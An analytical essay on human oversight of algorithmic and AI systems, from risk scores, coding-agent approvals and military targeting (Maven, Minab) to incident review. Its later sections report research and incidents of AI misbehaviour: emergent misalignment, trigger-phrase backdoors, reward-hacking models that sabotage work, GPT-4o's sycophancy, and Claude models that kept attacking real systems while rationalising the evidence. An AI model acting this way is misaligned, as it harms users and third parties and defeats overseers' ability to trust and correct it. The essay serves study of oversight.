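Allegheny had the most demanding formal requirement of the three public bodies and by far the most overrides, although its figure covers only the highest-risk calls. The supervisor's attitude may matter more than the requirement to ask. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it adopted the software, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more. A supervisor there therefore had a reason to welcome a well-argued request to close a call, while a Polish manager who feared scrutiny from above had a reason to refuse an override.

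Even in Allegheny, staff felt some pressure to agree with the score. For a 2022 study, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed call workers there and found that their reliance on the score depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, as well as on what they knew about a family that wasn't in the model's data.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges have more authority than caseworkers and can usually depart from a risk score without anyone's permission. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

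Many of the departures helped young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long been more lenient with young people, whom they consider less culpable. A judge who gives a high-scoring 19-year-old a short sentence may accept the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust. However, someone else suffers the consequences of that leniency if the 19-year-old commits another crime.

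Other overrides have harmed people with less power. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's research on Kentucky bail decisions, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the ratings more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in incarceration after the state adopted the scores. Following a score more closely doesn't reliably prevent disparities from growing, since a 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study found that they grew in the Virginia courts that appeared to use the scores most.

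Clerical mistakes in Maryland sometimes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation, a rough parallel to the Allegheny glitch. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny staff were also better at correcting one kind of error, in their case scores that were too low. Operators may most easily catch errors that conflict with what they were already inclined to do.

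### Developers who approve an AI agent's actions

A judge might see a few risk scores in a day, but a software developer may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests from a coding agent. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure includes requests that users never see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

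Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called checking every request "exhausting", and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. People probably understate this kind of carelessness in surveys.

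Developers check some requests more carefully than others, though. About 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These habits make sense if attention is scarce, but they only work when dangerous actions look dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

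Anthropic has also compared human approval with automated review in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When a person had approved the actions, 6.3% of sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% when an automated check had reviewed them. Users chose the method, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it is a poor guide to how often either method fails in ordinary use.

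Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on setting limits and agreeing a plan before the agent started, and on reviewing the code after it finished. They may have watched so rarely partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

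Their reviews relied on shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although the agent had sometimes written the tests too. One ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both could make the same mistake. Several trusted the agent most on work they knew least about, such as code that used an unfamiliar software library.

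One developer in the study read and approved every line of code because colleagues in meetings had to make decisions that relied on this developer knowing exactly how it worked. That is close to process accountability. Another developer, who was building prototypes, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Both approaches could be sensible, since a faulty prototype does little harm, but a deployer that wants line-by-line review may have to make reviewers expect to be questioned.

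Repetitive work with no visible effect can discourage operators, as can time pressure and fatigue. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found this light workload tolerable, but they disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference.

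The researchers then added two features to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them more contact with each other. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once during the study. A better interface also won't resolve this doubt for an operator on a hospital ward who reports a faulty dose and never hears back.

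### Whether oversight wears down the skills it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem gets worse over time because overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

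According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI agents add to this in several ways. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users turn to shortcuts. Users who no longer do the work lose the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake, and beginners may never acquire it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve bad actions, their approvals could teach later models that those actions are acceptable.

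Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who had an AI do their work, such as writing essays, rather than from people whose job was to check the AI. The two roles can be hard to separate, as with the Polish endoscopists who found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Reviewers still get practice if they form an independent view of each case but get almost none if they only click "approve", so the design of the job probably determines how much skill they lose.

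*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that in Allegheny County, less experienced call workers' decisions matched the software's score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the software existed. The newer workers might have lacked the skill to disagree, or they might have been trained to give the score more weight. If they lacked the skill, the county would become less able to catch a future glitch as its senior staff left, even if no individual worker got worse.

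Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions and help users reorient themselves before they intervene. They want deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying task. Practice takes time, and deployers usually buy the system to save time. Practice would be easiest to justify where a person has to take over when the system fails, as a doctor does when prescribing software goes down.

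### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven

Outsiders rarely know even how often operators override military systems. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other possible targets in drone footage and other data. It reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compared strikes there before and after Maven arrived.

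According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a higher death toll per strike. With so few strikes, the rise in the share that harmed civilians could be due to chance.

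Maven could have caused some of the increase in strikes, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But any of three other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military was using more private contractors.

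The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would reduce that problem but leave very few strikes to study. A better comparison would use a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven didn't arrive. Researchers would also need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

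Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This fairly challenges people who credit Maven with greater precision, but the same figures can't show that it increased harm. They also don't show what the operators did. Deaths could have risen because analysts accepted Maven's mistakes, because commanders ordered more strikes on correctly identified targets in places where civilians lived, or for both reasons.

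Shabibi also describes a case outside Somalia in which the AI's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a survivor, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim. If Maven detected the vehicle correctly, the question is what the commander knew about the people inside it and how much time there was to find out.

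## Investigations of recommendations that were followed or refused

An investigation of a single strike can sometimes show what the people approving Maven's targets knew, which strike totals can't. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and asked for anonymity. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

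### How the school became a recommended target

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) includes images showing that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website. The US military's targeting database still listed the building as a military facility.

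In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the tool had no link to the target database, so the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated its database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

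In February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom, the US command for the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, and the officials said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

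People still reviewed the targets afterwards. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers say that reviewers normally check planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab, or whether Centcom carried out *target vetting*, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

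The staff responsible for looking for civilians did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, reducing Centcom's from ten people to one, and the officials said that planners had also chosen not to involve the group. Its reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Nobody can be sure that a review would have saved the school, but the team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets.

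### What the UN mission could establish

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached its own conclusions in September 2026. The mission interviewed 73 people for its report, which also covered other events, and examined satellite images, videos and analyses of the weapons, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School* reports that the US did not answer the mission's requests for information.

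The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so they were not stray shots meant for the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the US had not met its duty under the laws of war to do everything feasible to verify the target, and this failure went "beyond mere negligence". The mission called the strike reckless, meaning that the US knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

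The evidence is strong on what the missiles hit and what anyone could have seen from outside, but weaker on recklessness, which depends on what people inside the US military knew. If every reviewer saw only the words "naval facility", perhaps no individual was aware of a risk to a school, even though the military as an institution had long known that its target records went out of date. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, but in their statements in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they attacked the Human Rights Council and didn't address the evidence.

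*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials' published accounts don't mention this intelligence. If the report is right, someone had a more specific reason to strike than an old database entry, and the outdated classification explains less than it seems to.

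### The dispute over AI's part in the error

The officials from the Pentagon's investigation said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't say where that expectation came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists, and argue that AI would probably have caught the error because it can compare images and search public records faster than analysts can.

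These accounts may all be factually correct. Analysts left a wrong entry in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation without necessarily malfunctioning, and some staff thought the software had checked something that nobody had checked. An AI system might well have found the school if someone had set it to look. The parties mostly disagree about whose job it was to look, and each has an interest in the answer. Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract, and military officials may prefer to blame software or budget cuts. Albergotti wrote in March, months before the officials described what Centcom staff had expected of Maven.

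The Minab site seems to have entered Maven from an existing list, rather than being identified by software in drone footage. Critics sometimes cite 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, but those figures probably don't apply here. Accounts differ on what Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, was doing. Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. Neither account establishes what Claude did with the Minab site, if anything.

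Errors like the one at Minab can happen without AI. In 1999, long before Maven, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Maven's main contribution may have been speed, because it let planners approve more targets in a day and left less time to question each one.

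Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already caught some anomalies. How much it helps depends on which sources it checks. Rereading the target database would find contradictions within the record, but would miss an entry that is consistently out of date. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would be independent of the database. Centcom staff had wrongly assumed that Maven was already checking the intelligence. Now that it does some of that checking, they may do even less of it themselves.

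### Why several reviewers gave little protection

A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. At Minab, each of them could have done their own job well and still let the strike go ahead. A lawyer asked whether US forces may attack an enemy naval facility would correctly answer yes, and the launch crew had the accurate coordinates it needed. If they all relied on the same record to classify the site as a naval facility, they all repeated its error.

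One reviewer searching for the targets online might have been more useful than the rest of the chain. If each search took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Centcom's old civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in about two working days, while the one person left would have needed about a month. Ten minutes may be optimistic for a building in a small Iranian town, but Albergotti notes that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

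The rush in February explains only the last missed chance. The wall had been standing for about a decade, and the analyst's remarks were more than six years old. No published account describes anyone objecting to the target in the final days. The reviewers may have had full authority to refuse it, but nothing on their screens looked wrong, so they had no reason to.

### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov had far less time than Centcom's staff, but he had reasons to doubt the machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

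Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would inform the military and political leadership. Missiles from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so the leadership needed his judgment within minutes. He reported a false alarm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* describes him as deciding whether to authorise a retaliatory attack, which he had no power to do.

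Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported only five. He knew that the satellite system was new and thought that the military had rushed it into service. The specialists who watched the satellites' images couldn't see a missile, although the light made it hard to see. Ground-based radar, which could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, never showed any. The cause of the false alarm turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds.

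Petrov recalled putting the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, far below what the threshold formula requires for reporting one. A false report of an attack could have started a war. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet leadership would have lost minutes of warning, but a faster retaliation would not have saved the cities under attack. He therefore had good reason to report a false alarm even though he was unsure.

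It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. In 2006, Russia's mission to the UN stated that neither side could have decided to launch on data from a single system, and that radar and other sources would have had to confirm the warning. Russia had an interest in making its arsenal look safe, but the radars existed and showed nothing. However, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier and its leaders feared an American first strike, so they might have believed an officer who confirmed the attack. Much of the story also depends on Petrov's memory, since the incident stayed secret until the 1990s.

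By his account, a general praised him, but his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He thought the military gave him no reward because the false alarm had embarrassed the people responsible for the system.

### Robodebt's ignored objections

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm over several years. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple calculation to look for welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. The system divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

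Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, as if the person had hidden income while on benefits. The government demanded the money back unless the person could prove otherwise, which often meant finding payslips that were several years old.

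A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It could compel testimony and documents, so it could trace each objection through the government, which the UN mission could not do at Minab. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed averaging didn't fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 still indicated that no new legislation was needed.

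Staff who worked on the debts could see the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, knew that her department had previously asked employers for payroll records before raising a debt, as an independent check on the averaged figure. The new process largely abandoned this check. In early 2017, she wrote to the head of the department describing what was going wrong. Senior officials responded, but the scheme continued.

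In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions. Carney's rulings stayed private, and each protected only one person. The government did not renew his appointment when it ended later that year, though this doesn't prove that his rulings were the reason.

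The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017. The royal commission found that the departments misled the Ombudsman's office, whose report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not call it unlawful. Officials then cited that report to defend the scheme. In 2018, a law firm hired by the government sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped using averaging only in November 2019, when a debtor's case was about to test it in the Federal Court.

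The scheme lasted partly because the budget already counted on more than A$1 billion in savings, so anyone who agreed with the critics would have had to explain a large shortfall. The departments that had designed and defended the scheme also kept receiving the objections to it. By the time it ended, the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

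### How the three arrangements compare

| | Minab | Petrov | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days for the final review, years to correct the record | Minutes | Over four years |
| Independent information | Satellite images and the school's website, apparently unused | Knowledge of how an attack would look, visual images, later radar | Payroll records, which staff largely stopped requesting |
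| Authority to refuse | Commanders could drop the target | Petrov could call the alarm false, but not decide on retaliation | The tribunal could cancel single debts, and only senior officials or ministers could stop the scheme |
| Route for escalation | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database | A direct line to superiors | Several routes, most leading back to the responsible departments |
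| Consequences for staff | None announced | A reprimand at the time, foreign awards decades later | Findings of misconduct against some officials, years later |

Petrov had the least time and made the best decision, so more time alone would not have fixed the other two cases. He could compare the warning with what he knew a real attack should look like, and his superiors were waiting for his opinion. A Centcom reviewer with another week and the same database entry would probably still have approved the school as a target. Robodebt's critics had the right information and years to present it, but they needed someone with the power to stop the scheme and no stake in its savings, and they found that only in court.

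Minab and Robodebt therefore call for different remedies. In the Minab case, better training in how to refuse a target would have helped little, because the reviewers saw no reason to refuse. A rule requiring someone to check a source outside the database might have saved the school. That rule would have helped less in Australia, where officials already had legal advice against the scheme and continued it.

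The consequences were uneven. Petrov waited more than 20 years for recognition, which came from abroad and included the €25,000 Dresden Prize in 2013. In 2024, five years after the averaging stopped, a public-service inquiry found that twelve current and former Australian officials had breached their code of conduct over Robodebt. In October 2026, the reporter Jeremy Scahill said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* that the US had announced no compensation for the families affected by the Minab strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported the same month that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the findings until after the elections, and that both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the findings' release.

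In November, a Republican congressman proposed impeaching Hegseth, partly for dismantling civilian protections. The House sent the proposal to a committee by 211 votes to 204, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian news site 72news.ru, reported that the US had still not named a cause for the strike. Until it does, other commands using Maven have to rely on leaks to learn what went wrong.

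### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

The analyst's remarks from 2019 look like an obvious warning now that we know what happened to the building. At the time, they may have been one entry among thousands about new walls and repainted roofs, most of them unimportant. To judge how careless it was to miss them, an investigator would need to know how many similar remarks there were and how often they mattered. Hindsight is less of a problem with the Robodebt objections, because the lawyers and the tribunal identified the actual fault years before the scheme collapsed.

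Investigators also choose cases by their outcome. If an officer had removed a wrongly listed clinic from the target list in February 2026, that would have prevented a disaster, and probably nobody would have opened an inquiry. Mistaken strikes on empty buildings may also go unnoticed. Writing about 1983, MIT Sloan Management Review similarly points out that nobody knows how often the warning systems correctly raised no alarm.

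Petrov is famous because he was right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii reported an unusually large group of approaching aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant who took the call, knew that American bombers were due from the same general direction and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Tyler, like Petrov, had used outside knowledge to dismiss an alarming report from a new system, and his explanation was reasonable given what he knew.

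## Reviewing and suspending a system after harmful outputs

A doctor who refuses to give the 50 mg of morphine protects one patient. If the doctor also reports the recommendation, the hospital can review the system and may be able to act before anyone dies, whereas the investigators of Minab and Robodebt could act only after people had died.

### The steps of a review

The hospital first has to decide how much to switch off. It could withdraw the whole prescribing system, stop only the opioid recommendations, or keep everything running while a pharmacist checks each high dose. A narrow restriction preserves more good advice, but at first nobody knows how far the fault extends. It is usually safer to start with a broad restriction and relax it as the review rules out faults in other parts of the system.

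Staff should save a copy of the patient's record as the system read it, along with the output, software version and settings, before anyone corrects the record. If a clerk separates the two merged records first, the system may recommend 5 mg when reviewers test it, and they may conclude that the doctor misread the screen.

Reviewers then try to reproduce the output. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same input every time, but a language model's answers can vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of producing it, and reviewers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Once they can reproduce the output, they can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the record or the software version.

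To find other affected patients, the hospital should look for every merged record, since merging caused the error. A search for very high doses would miss a patient whose merged record hid an allergy or led to a dose that was too low. The hospital should tell the provider even before it knows the cause, because other hospitals may have the same fault. The law may also require it to notify the authorities.

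The hospital should set the conditions for returning the system to use before staff get impatient to have it back. It might require 3,000 varied test cases without a dangerous dose, which would show with 95% confidence that the error rate in such cases is below about 1 in 1,000. It should also replay the original failure, although a replay tests the repair only against known failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in staff access to a model that had misbehaved in ways earlier tests missed. When redeploying the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be low-severity.

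### Causes and their remedies

| Cause | What points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | Correcting the input corrects the output | Repair the data source and recalculate past outputs |
| Badly specified goal | The system does well by its own measure but harms people | Change what the system aims for, then retrain it |
| Changed conditions | The same version still does well on older cases | Retrain it, or limit it to the conditions it suits |
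| Tampering | The software, data or instructions differ from the approved copy | Restore a clean copy and close the route the intruder used |
| Fault from training | The problem persists with correct inputs and approved instructions | Return to an earlier model or retrain |

A badly specified goal is harder to find than the bad input data behind Allegheny County's glitch, because every input may be accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked Black patients too low. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

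In April 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and a sepsis warning system began raising spurious alerts, so the hospital switched it off. Harmful outputs can also result from tampering by someone inside the provider. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed its standing instructions without authorisation, a problem that retraining the model would not have fixed.

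### Emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, can make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to those examples. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, when a user mentioned being bored, the fine-tuned model might suggest taking a large dose of sleeping pills.

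When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, fine-tuning on the same code did not make the model give harmful answers. The model had apparently learned something broader from the original examples, roughly to harm people who ask for help. The researchers also trained a version to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It gave harmful answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a reviewer who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model and found almost no harmful answers.

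Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Suppressing this pattern reduced the harmful answers, and so did further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

Retraining a system may not always be enough to repair it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training would also sabotage other work. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so.

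A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write billing notes should also test its advice on doses and compare the answers with the original model's. If only the fine-tuned version is dangerous, the hospital can go back to the original.

### Harmful advice from Tessa and GPT-4o

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed it to deliver a prevention course using prewritten replies. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, the course reduced their concerns about weight and shape. In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell tested Tessa and reported that it had advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself weekly. This is standard dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

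A NEDA official at first publicly called Maxwell's account a lie. The psychologist Alexis Conason then got similar advice from Tessa, and NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a feature that generated new answers, so the system that gave the advice was different from the one tested in the trial. NEDA said it had never approved the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it.

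OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

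OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised by Sunday that the model was flattering users. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery. The problem was mainly a badly specified goal, because one of the changes rewarded the model during training for responses that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement.

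Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches because of testers' doubts, even when the metrics look good.

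The user trial was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault. A flattering model would probably do well on them. The testers' judgment was more independent, but vague. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. The company could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

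In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns. TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, including honesty about its own actions. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now act on its testers' concerns about a model with good metrics.

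OpenAI still has a commercial reason to use the feedback. To Vima's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to make better use of signals from users. Using these signals had greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

### Harmful action in the 2026 incidents

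Two major reviews in 2026 examined harmful actions by AI agents that had no operator approving each step. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

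Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept describing the targets in its written reasoning as part of a simulation. Anthropic tested that explanation for the September assessment. Reviewers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to treat it as coming from a real system.

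Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Isolating the tests from the internet fixes the configuration error but not the models' behaviour, which needs a separate remedy.

The company found no single root cause for that behaviour, but it regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose this version partly because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.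 The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower.

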